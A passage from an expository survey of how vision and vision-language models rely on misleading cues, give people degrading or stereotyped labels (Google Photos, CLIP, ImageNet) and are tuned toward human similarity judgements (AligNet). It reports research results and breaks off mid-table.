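A vision-language model can label the Waterbirds pictures zero-shot, without any training on the task. Its training data included many photographs of ducks on ponds, but not the Waterbirds training set, where 95% of the backgrounds match the bird. According to *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), InternVL2.5-8B was right 72% of the time when the background matched the bird and 54% when it conflicted.

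*SpurLens* (2025) reports significant gaps of this kind in every vision-language model it tested on Waterbirds, but warns that the pasted pictures may cause errors for other reasons. Pasting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the pictures with matching backgrounds are pasted together too.

CLIP classifies a picture zero-shot by comparing it with several written descriptions and choosing the closest. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares encoders and descriptions on one version of Waterbirds. A small CLIP encoder scored 82.5% to 84.5% with three ways of describing the birds, while a larger one reached 95.1%, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the wording. Even accurate models had lower confidence when the background conflicted with the bird.

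Some prompting methods name the background. The prompts in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) include "A photo of a forest background" and "A photo of a landbird in forest", so that the method can separate the scene from the bird. *SAGE* (2025) instead chooses the prompts that most clearly separate the possible labels, so the background doesn't have to be named. It reports better zero-shot accuracy on four datasets, without fine-tuning.

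*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on 124 kinds of misleading cue in more ordinary pictures. In one picture, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, which may lead a model to answer that it is raining. All 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had started from questions that GPT-4o got wrong. On newly generated pictures with the same cues, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

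The most effective prompt was an instruction to list possible misleading features first and then answer without relying on them. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 37.9% to 51.6% and GPT-4o's from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking Qwen only to reason step by step did not change its score on these pictures. The more effective instruction still left many errors, as did the foreground prompts in the tests on blended photographs.

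Fine-tuning helped more than prompting. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures with some of the cues and tested it on cues it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Training only on the original pictures, with one per cue instead of ten, raised it to 45.6%. The fine-tuning test covered only about 25 kinds of cue, while the prompts were tested on all 124, but the difference in results is too large for this to explain easily.

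The fine-tuned model's performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. An umbrella usually means rain, so a model that learns to rely less on such cues loses some useful evidence as well as misleading evidence.

### Turning written expectations into corrections

A vision-language model can also help correct another model. Hospitals and factories often use small classifiers for a single task. An expert who knows that a classifier is using the wrong cue would normally have to mark the irrelevant area in many pictures. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this marking with a short written description of each label. The description of a malignant skin lesion, for example, mentions asymmetry, irregular borders and several colours.

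Their program first estimates how much each pixel raised the classifier's score for the label, and groups the influential pixels into seven regions. GPT-4o receives the picture, the regions and the description, and judges whether each region is relevant. The program then fine-tunes the classifier with the loss

loss = −log(probability of the right label) + λ × Σᵢ (Aᵢ × sᵢ)².

Here Aᵢ is 1 if pixel i lies in an irrelevant region and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the classifier's output. The second term penalises the classifier for depending on the irrelevant regions, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

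The researchers did not use Waterbirds. They tested the method on knee X-rays, where a letter at the edge of the image appeared mostly with healthy knees, and on skin photographs, where coloured bandages appeared mostly beside benign lesions. The supplement to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* gives these results for the average over the four groups and for the worst group:

| Method | Knees, average | Knees, worst | Skin, average | Skin, worst |
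|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 57.1% | 2.6% | 68.7% | 17.7% |
| Training on equal-sized groups | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Corrections from GPT-4o | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |

The corrections raised the worst-group scores without lowering the average, which no other method in the table did. But both worst-group scores are still below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so neither classifier would be safe to use. Last-layer retraining, which was very effective for birds, made results slightly worse on both tasks, possibly because only ten malignant pictures in the training set contained bandages, leaving very few examples for balancing the groups.

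A better vision-language model gives better corrections. GPT-4o correctly rejected 87% of the knee X-ray regions that contained a letter, and GPT-5 rejected all of them. The gain in the worst group was 16 points with GPT-4o and 20 with GPT-5.

Koebler and colleagues also showed 18 people the areas that influenced the classifiers before and after correction. In 86% of cases, the participants found that the corrected version better fitted their expectations. They were data scientists familiar with medical imaging, so the study does not show whether a radiologist or dermatologist would agree.

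### Finding the misleading cue

One objection to most of these remedies is that someone must first know which cue is misleading. This also applies to Koebler and colleagues' method. Their written descriptions cover only the knees and lesions, but the researchers also tell GPT-4o outright in its prompts that the bandages and letters are misleading.

Knowing the misleading cue approximately may be enough. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with celebrity photographs in which gender was a misleading cue for hair colour. They gave Group DRO labels for lipstick, as a proxy for gender, and for four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

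Another approach is to find the pictures on which the cue fails. In Just Train Twice, a first model trains only briefly, so it tends to make errors where an easy cue gives the wrong answer. A second model then trains with more weight on the pictures the first one got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues list the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, not far below Group DRO's 91.4%. The method needs no group labels for the training pictures, but its developers used group labels on a separate validation set to choose the settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them.

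Koebler and colleagues instead search the pictures on which the classifier is most certain, because an easy cue tends to produce confident answers. Of the knee X-rays they selected this way, 56% contained a letter, compared with 25% of a random selection. This narrows the search, but someone still has to recognise that the letter is irrelevant.

A broader search can require a lot of human checking. Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and used GPT-4o to identify which errors came from a misleading cue. It flagged 1,717, of which human reviewers accepted only 194. For each of these, the researchers generated pictures with and without the suspected cue. They kept the 124 for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

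The final check makes it likely that these cues mislead models. But the search began with answers that were wrong according to an existing answer key, so it could not find a cue that had also misled the people who wrote the key.

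## Wrong labels on photographs of people

The people who write an answer key may be prejudiced. This hardly matters when the photographs show water birds, but a label on a photograph of a person can be insulting as well as wrong. Developers have tried to stop software from giving people false or degrading labels by blocking words, changing the available labels, deleting categories from the training data and balancing the data.

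### Blocking a word

On 28 June 2015, the web developer Jacky Alciné was looking through his pictures in Google Photos, which had begun to sort photographs by content. The software had labelled a series of photographs of him and a friend at a concert "gorilla", according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). Both are Black, and the comparison is a centuries-old racist insult.

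Google apologised and blocked the label. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes searches of a collection of 40,000 pictures. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it blocked these words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked.

Five years later, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) described a test with 44 pictures in which Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no apes or monkeys of any kind. Apple's app gave the same results, except that a search for "gorilla" found a picture of Gorilla Tape, which has the word printed on it.

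No retest seems to have been published since. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google Photos* says that the block remains "nearly a decade later" but describes no test. Google still blocks some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" returned nothing, while searches for "hemp" found the pictures.

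A block changes a model's output but not the model itself. A company can impose it at once, and it guarantees that nobody will see the word "gorilla" on a photograph of a person. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few photographs of Black people. Google says that it has since diversified its data, but the block prevents outsiders from checking whether the model still makes the error. The newspaper also reports that, years after the incident, Google's Nest security camera misidentified some Black people as animals in an internal test. Google fixed the fault before the feature reached customers.

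Google Lens, which uses a photograph to search the web, did not name a gorilla in the 2023 test but returned other photographs of gorillas as visual matches. The system had evidently encoded what a gorilla looks like.

Without the label, people can't search for their zoo photographs, but Google told the newspaper that its benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, also supported removing the label, "at least for a while", because so few people need it.

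Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each had 100 photographs of people, an error rate of one in 100 million would still label people as gorillas in 500 photographs. An ordinary accuracy score would not register such a low rate. Accuracy also counts every error equally, so labelling a chimpanzee a gorilla lowers the score as much as labelling a person one.

Facebook responded to a similar error in much the same way. In 2021 its software offered people watching a video of Black men more "videos about primates". According to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), the company apologised and disabled the recommendation feature.

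### Rewording the options

Google could block a word because it controlled the list of labels, but anyone who uses CLIP can write their own list. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when that list contains insults. They gave CLIP 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a set of face photographs annotated with race, gender and age. The options were 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

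CLIP chose a non-human label for 4.9% of the pictures. It chose a crime label for 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The rates by race were:

| Group in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

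Young people received these labels especially often, so the researchers added the label "child". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the share of children aged 3 to 9 given a non-human or crime label then fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. The share fell less for ages 10 to 19, from 29.5% to 14.7%, perhaps because "child" does not suit most teenagers. It hardly changed for people over 70.

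One added word can do this because CLIP's labels compete with each other. If sₖ is the similarity between the picture and label k, and T is a constant learned in training, then

p(label k) = exp(sₖ / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T)].

Suppose that, for a photograph of a boy, the term exp(s / T) is 3 for "thief", 2 for "Latino man" and 5 for the other 19 labels together, with none of them above 1. "Thief" is then the most probable label, at 3/10. Adding "child" with a value of 20 raises the total to 30, so "child" becomes the most probable label, at 20/30, and "thief" falls to 3/30.

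The list of classes is therefore a kind of prompt, since the user supplies it as text along with the picture and it changes the answer without changing the weights. It also has the limits of a prompt, because adding "child" hides the association between this face and theft without weakening it. In the example, "thief" is still one and a half times as probable as "Latino man", and a user who leaves out "child" will get the old result.

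White faces had the highest rate of crime labels, contrary to the usual stereotype. Competition between labels may also explain this result. Captions seldom mention that a person is white, so "white man" may score low against other labels even for a picture of a white man.

The simplest change to the list would be to leave out "thief" and "criminal", since a face is no evidence of either. Agarwal and colleagues included them as a provocation, so their figures show what a careless or malicious list can produce, not how often CLIP would give people insulting labels in ordinary use.

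The scoring rule can also hide an association. In another test, the researchers labelled photographs of members of the US Congress with every occupation whose probability passed a threshold. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

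Changes to training can alter the associations themselves, though not always all of them. *DataComp* (2023) repeated the FairFace test with models trained on filtered web pictures in which the faces were blurred. The rate of non-human labels was at most 0.1% in every group, but crime labels remained common.

### Deleting the categories

ImageNet's category names already included insults, whereas the researchers in the CLIP audit supplied the insults themselves. The full collection has more than 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Its creators took the category names from WordNet, a dictionary-like database begun in the 1980s, gathered candidate pictures from search engines, and paid crowdworkers to confirm that each picture fitted its category.

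In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen describe how ImageNet labels photographs of people. A child wearing sunglasses appears under "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob". "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" are separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show the difference. To make the labels visible, Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see how it labeled them. In Euronews' *Everyday people* (2019), the ImageNet team responds that the dataset "deserves to be critically examined".

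The ImageNet team had already taken the pictures of people offline in January 2019. In September, as ImageNet Roulette drew wide attention, it announced that it would permanently remove some of them. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains how the team chose which to remove. Twelve graduate students went through the 2,832 person categories and marked 1,593 as offensive, such as slurs, or sensitive, such as "orphan". Those categories contained about 600,000 pictures.

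Many of the 1,239 remaining categories were inoffensive but described things a photograph can't show, such as being a philanthropist. The researchers therefore asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each word brings a picture to mind. "Skier" scored 4.50 and "job candidate" 2.64. The researchers recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4, which left 158 categories containing about 11% of the original pictures of people.

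The ratings are an imperfect filter. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, presumably because the raters could picture a daughter, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes daughters from other women and girls. The surviving categories can also be stereotyped, because search engines return the most typical pictures. For example, nearly every beekeeper in ImageNet is standing near bees.

Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on those that scored at least 4, and 53.0% of the time on the rest. The gap is small, so high accuracy doesn't show that a category is visible. Accuracy was 89% for "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times), because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts.

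Deletion works well for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, since the classifier can't output a label that isn't on its list. But most "ImageNet-trained" classifiers never had these labels. They learned from the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition, where the only categories of people are scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Deletion is harder to apply to CLIP, which learned from free text on the web and has no fixed list of categories.

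In The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcome the removal as a first step but doubt that "technical de-biasing" can resolve the deeper problems. In their essay, they argue that no one can collect and label pictures of people from a neutral position, so deleting the offensive terms leaves open the main question of who decides what a picture means. They also point out that people have already downloaded the pictures and trained systems on them. Once a dataset is offline, researchers who want to trace a fault in such a system can no longer inspect the data it was trained on.

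The doubts were at least partly justified. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined past and present versions of the dataset and reported duplicates, erroneous images, dehumanising content and a lack of consent from the people shown.

### Balancing the data

Even a collection without a single insulting label can teach a model that pilots are men. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, distinguish two faults of this kind. Representation bias means that a group appears more or less often than it should, and association bias means that a label accompanies one group more often than another. For men, women and the label "pilot",

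representation bias = |share of pictures showing men − target share|

and

association bias = |share of men labelled "pilot" − share of women labelled "pilot"|.

Suppose a collection has 600 pictures of men, 60 of them pilots, and 400 pictures of women, 10 of them pilots. If the target share for each group is 50%, the representation bias is 10 percentage points, and the association bias is 10% − 2.5% = 7.5 points. Dropping 50 male pilots and 150 other men leaves 400 men and 400 women, with 10 pilots in each group, so both biases fall to zero.

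The researchers' program looks for such a selection across many occupations at once. It computes a weight for each example, much as in the reweighting of bird photographs, and uses the weights to decide which examples to drop. It kept about 90% of the examples in their data.

A model might still connect pilots with men indirectly, because cockpits look like machines and machines tend to appear with men in other pictures. The researchers therefore made another version of the data that also removed the correlation between gender and a list of such intermediate concepts, including "computer" and "briefcase".

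They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion pairs of images and texts. To measure representation bias, they compared how well the models matched "man" and "woman" to each of 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Few of the pictures show people, so the average difference between the two words should be close to zero. Balancing the training data reduced the difference, and including the go-betweens reduced it further, especially in models that had more training data and represented each picture and text with a longer list of numbers.

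Balancing also reduced association bias, measured by how differently the models scored occupations for photographs of men and of women. The go-betweens made this bias worse, probably because the program could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

The two biases also responded differently to later training. The last data used in training had the most influence on representation bias, even if it made up only 10% of the total, so fine-tuning on balanced data is enough to correct it. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing from the start.

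Much association bias remained after balancing. In one test, SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, was given a photograph of a man and one of a woman and had to pick the nurse, for example. For the most skewed occupation, balancing cut the gap between how often the model picked each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace. The model still picked one gender about 65% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without bias. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient" on its own.

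Balancing had mixed effects on other abilities. It made the original CLIP models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because the program had mostly dropped pictures of people, who appear in over 40% of the pictures in one matching test. With SigLIP and better-filtered data, both abilities improved slightly.

These experiments covered only gender and occupations, so they don't show whether balancing by race might similarly weaken the association between some faces and "criminal". Collecting the missing pictures can also do harm. According to The New York Times, Google hired contractors in 2019 to scan the faces of more people with dark skin, and the contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

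### Larger models and larger datasets

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models are less biased, as might be expected if bias were just another kind of error. It covered 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These are CLIP-type models, which choose among written labels instead of writing an answer.

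The researchers compared ordinary ImageNet accuracy with worst-group accuracy on two other tasks. One was Sagawa and colleagues' test of hair colour in celebrity photographs, where models usually do worst on blond men. In the other, models had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows how closely the models' ranking by size matched their ranking by score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

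| | ImageNet | Hair colour | Car type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have better training data too, so the researchers made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by an average of 2.6 points. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points for hair colour and 4.2 points for cars. But the car results varied widely, with 12 gains and 13 losses, and in one model family accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 34.4% with a single step up in size. Size seems to have no dependable effect on this task, either good or bad.

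Sarridis and colleagues put more hope in careful selection of the training data. On the car task, models trained on one curated set averaged 78.7%, and those trained on an uncurated set of similar size averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute the whole gap to curation, but the models trained on the two sets also differ in design. The study also compared models trained on a filtered dataset with models trained on an unfiltered one. Both groups averaged 62.0% on cars, although the models trained on filtered data did 28 points better on hair colour.

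Neither task involves degrading labels, which more data may affect differently. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compares models trained on 400 million and about 2 billion web samples by testing them on 597 face photographs with eight labels, including "human being" and "criminal". With the larger training set, the average probability assigned to "criminal" for photographs of Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65, while accuracy on ImageNet improved by 1.5%. This is only one pair of datasets, but it shows that a model's labelling of people can get worse even as its object recognition improves.

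### What counts as a right label

The label "gorilla" was wrong because the photograph plainly showed that Alciné was a person. "Criminal" is a different kind of error, because nothing visible in a portrait could justify the label, even if the person had a conviction. "Orphan" may be true, but software still should not put that label on a child's photograph.

Researchers could use most people's answer as the standard for the cat with elephant skin, but that standard fails here because ImageNet's labels had already passed a vote. Several crowdworkers had to agree before a picture entered a category, so a model that called the child in sunglasses a "loser" would be marked correct. Training a model to match the statistics of human labelling more closely would reproduce the fault more faithfully. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* quotes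 Google as conceding that "an accurate model may learn or even amplify" biases in its data.

Relying on stored knowledge is also less desirable here than it was for a dog whose fourth leg is out of sight. When a picture doesn't show whether a pilot is a man or a woman, a model that guesses the usual gender repeats the stereotype that balancing is meant to remove. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues want the model to favor neither gender in such cases, but their method works with any target share, and they leave open which associations are acceptable. People have to decide that on moral grounds. So far, a dozen graduate students have made the decision in one case and a company's managers in another.

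People who agree that a label does harm may not agree on the remedy. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identifies four types of harm that image labels can do to people and shows that reducing one can conflict with reducing another. For instance, a service that never labels people by race avoids getting anyone's race wrong, but it can't help someone find pictures of Black women. When WIRED's reporters searched Google Photos for "black woman" in 2018, it returned black-and-white photographs of women.

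## Fine-tuning on human judgements of similarity

People can correct a model by judging similarity, without labelling any images. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Given a lizard, a dog and a fern, most people would probably pick the fern, since the other two are animals. These judgements contain no insulting labels, but they can still reflect stereotypes.

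A vision encoder can also be used for the odd-one-out task: a program finds the two pictures whose lists of numbers are most alike and picks the third as the odd one out. THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 objects, comes with 4.7 million choices made by 12,340 people. ViT-B, a common type of image classifier, matched those choices 34.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trace the problem to how encoders organise broad categories. ViT-B, for example, represents lizards much like some plants and fruits that have similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Training on ImageNet teaches a classifier to distinguish 1,000 categories but does not reward placing lizards nearer to dogs than to fruit. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022)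 reports that larger ImageNet models did not consistently agree better with people, and that the training data and objective mattered more than model size.

Muttenthaler and colleagues' own remedy, AligNet, adds human judgements to finished encoders. *Nature* published the work in November 2025.

### From three similarities to an answer

To compare two pictures, AligNet multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the products. Suppose this gives a similarity of 2 for the lizard and the dog, 1 for the lizard and the fern, and 0 for the dog and the fern. The fern is the odd one out if the other two pictures form the most similar pair, so its probability is

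p(fern) = exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)] = 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67.

In the same way, the dog gets 0.24 and the lizard 0.09. (AligNet also divides the student models' similarities by a constant first.) The uncertainty score is the entropy of these probabilities:

uncertainty = −(0.67 ln 0.67 + 0.24 ln 0.24 + 0.09 ln 0.09) ≈ 0.83.

The uncertainty score is 0 when one picture has all the probability and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. If the similarity of the lizard and the dog rose from 2 to 4, the fern's probability would rise to 0.94 and the uncertainty score would fall to 0.27.

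### A teacher and its students

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that fine-tuning an encoder directly on the THINGS judgements nearly always made it worse at classifying ImageNet pictures from a single example. The fine-tuned encoders also matched the THINGS judgements less well than AligNet did. The likely reason is overfitting, because the millions of judgements cover only 1,854 pictures.

They therefore used the human data to adjust one model, the teacher, which they then used to judge many more pictures. The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text. They kept its weights frozen and fitted only a linear transformation, which replaces each number in the list representing a picture with a weighted sum of all the numbers in that list, plus a constant. They also penalised large changes, to preserve what the encoder already represents about closely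 related pictures.

The targets for this step were probabilities, because one person's answer to a triplet doesn't show whether the choice was easy. The researchers first fitted a statistical model to the THINGS data to estimate how people's answers to each triplet would divide. The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. The human ceiling is 66.67%, because people's answers are inconsistent.

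Next, a clustering program used the teacher's transformed lists to sort the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures into groups. The researchers drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another. Random triplets, which mostly show three unrelated things, gave consistently worse results in later tests.

For each triplet, the teacher gives three probabilities, such as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Together they form a soft label, whereas a hard label would be a single answer, such as "fern". No person judged these triplets, so the labels are estimates of what people would say.

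Finally, the researchers fine-tuned other encoders, the students, to reproduce the soft labels, a process called distillation. The first term of the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each picture in the triplet, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. It then averages the three logarithms, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The divergence is 0 if the student matches the teacher exactly, and would be about 0.44 if the student swapped the probabilities of the fern and the dog. A second term penalises moving the student's weights far from their original values.

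The seven students were three ImageNet classifiers of different sizes, an encoder trained by writing captions, two encoders trained on images alone and a smaller SigLIP. Their agreement with the THINGS judgements ranged from 34.8% to 51.2% before fine-tuning and from 59.4% to 62.5% after.

### Broad and fine distinctions

To test the students on other judgements, the researchers collected a set called Levels from 473 people, with five answers for each triplet. Coarse triplets show three different kinds of thing, and fine triplets show three pictures from one category. Class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives the share of triplets for which a model picked the same picture as most people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

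| Triplets | Original encoders | After AligNet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.3% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

The encoders improved most on the coarse triplets, as the researchers had expected from the lizards and fruit. Six of the seven also improved on fine judgements and the other stayed the same, although the THINGS data contain no comparisons within a category.

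Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading vision-language models at the time, scored below all seven tuned encoders on coarse and class-boundary triplets but beat five of them on fine triplets. The comparison favours the tuned encoders because they had trained on this task with pictures from ImageNet, which is also the source of the pictures in Levels. Gemini received one prompt, with instructions to answer before explaining.

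How much retraining an encoder needed depended on its earlier training. For the smaller SigLIP, the linear transformation alone raised coarse agreement from 46.9% to 68.2%, and full fine-tuning raised it to only 68.5%. SigLIP's encoder evidently already contained the information needed, just as the networks trained on Waterbirds could already recognise the birds. For ViT-B, the transformation raised agreement only from 36.1% to 41.0%, while fine-tuning raised it to 67.7%.

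The students scored 8 to 19 points lower on the coarse triplets when the researchers repeated the distillation with a teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgements. The researchers also picked 200 pairs of pictures on which two versions of ViT-B, one tuned with human data and one without, disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were in meaning. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the similarities from the version tuned with human data, and −0.12 with those from the other. Because the researchers picked the pairs with the largest disagreements, the contrast is bigger than it would be for ordinary pairs.

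Networks may be able to learn a similar organisation without anyone collecting new human judgements for the training. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained to sort ImageNet pictures into only 2 to 64 broad classes, which came from other networks' representations or from raw pixels. These networks matched the THINGS judgements better than networks trained on 1,000 classes, and better than pretrained DINO and CLIP-type models.

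AligNet also made the encoders' uncertainty more like people's. Participants in the Levels study took a median of 3.25 seconds on coarse triplets and 2.04 seconds on class-boundary ones, and they tended to take longer on triplets they disagreed on. For coarse triplets, the original encoders' uncertainty scores had almost no relation to these times, with rank correlations from −0.01 to 0.18. Tuning clearly raised the correlations, to between 0.48 and 0.51 according to the paper's main text, or "close to" 0.4 according to its supplement.

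### Agreeing with the majority more than people do

On coarse triplets, the tuned encoders agreed with the majority 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 61.92% for individual people. The encoders can score higher than individuals because answers are scored against the majority's choice, which individuals often don't share.

If three of five people pick the fern, one picks the dog and one picks the lizard, an encoder that picks the fern scores 100% on this triplet. The researchers score people by comparing each person's answer with the most common answer among the other four. The three who picked the fern match it and the other two don't, so people score 60%. A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore score higher than the people whose answers defined it.

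A model that reproduced the variety of human answers, picking the fern 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, would also score only 60% on average. Beyond a certain point, then, a higher score makes a model less like any individual person. The tuned encoders predict the typical answer well, but that doesn't mean they perceive similarity better than people do.

The two scores also use slightly different answer keys, because the models' key includes all five people's answers, while each person's key leaves out their own. With so few answers per triplet, another five people might well produce a different majority. The ceiling also depends on how it is calculated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which also scores models on THINGS triplets against people's most common choice, uses a test-retest ceiling of 86.3%.

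The majority is a reasonable standard for arranging a photo library the way most customers would expect, but a poor one for deciding whether a single answer is a misreading. On coarse triplets, people depart from the majority of the others about 38% of the time, and the study's instructions allowed them to choose by meaning or appearance. Someone who picks the dog because the lizard and the fern are both green has not misread anything. The soft labels preserve some of this disagreement during training, but the accuracy score does not reflect it.

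### Whether it helps with other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that the tuned encoders are also more useful. They tested four encoders on ten sets of pictures, such as birds, flowers and pets, with one labelled example per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 tests, and DINOv2's accuracy on the pets rose by a factor of 2.7. The paper plots the other eight results but does not explain why AligNet did not improve accuracy in those tests.

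The tuned encoders also did better when the training and test pictures showed different members of a category, such as Dalmatians in one and poodles in the other. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on damaged pictures and on drawings and sculptures. Tuning SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, had a negligible or harmful effect on its performance on ImageNet-A and similar test sets.

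Most of the gain from single examples came from distillation from the unadjusted teacher, perhaps because the students were learning from a larger model with better training data. Adding the human judgements brought a further small but statistically significant gain. The judgements may matter more when the test uses unfamiliar members of a category. In that test, even the teacher improved after training on its own soft labels, and it had no stronger model to learn from.

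Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, found that the benefit of fine-tuning on human judgements depends on which similarities people judged. They fine-tuned CLIP, DINO and other encoders on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures was more like a third. The three pictures show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. The researchers used only triplets whose six to ten raters all agreed.

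This training improved counting in 35 of 36 comparisons. The test estimates the number of objects in a picture from the known counts of the most similar pictures in a collection. On computer-generated scenes, DINOv2's average error fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84. The tuned encoders were also better at finding a shop's picture of a garment from a customer's photograph. CLIP's first result was correct 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%. In most cases, the encoders also improved at outlining objects and estimating depth.

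Classification of ordinary photographs got worse in 35 of 42 comparisons. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that judgements of appearance are unhelpful when things that look alike belong to different categories. Two species of flower may have the same colour and pose, for example, so training an encoder to treat their pictures as similar makes the species harder to tell apart.

Fine-tuning on the same number of THINGS triplets made both counting and finding garments worse. This fits Muttenthaler and colleagues' experience with direct training on THINGS, although the tasks were different. An elephant is more like a dog than like an airplane whether a picture shows three elephants or four, so an encoder trained on such judgements may lose details that counting requires. The amount of training also matters, since even with NIGHTS, the gain in finding garments began to shrink after about 1,000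 training steps.

Other results also suggest that agreement with people and usefulness can diverge. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that changes that usually raise classification accuracy, such as larger models and longer training, lowered agreement with human perception in a test on distorted pictures. However, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that encoders were easier for people to interpret if they agreed better with people's coarse judgements, though not if they agreed better with fine ones.

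### Prompting for the same judgements

Vision-language models can attempt the task from a prompt alone. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 453,642 THINGS triplets, using one prompt for an immediate answer and another for step-by-step reasoning. They also fine-tuned each model on 80,000 triplets, mixed with ordinary image tasks to limit forgetting.

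| Parameters | Immediate answer | Step by step | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
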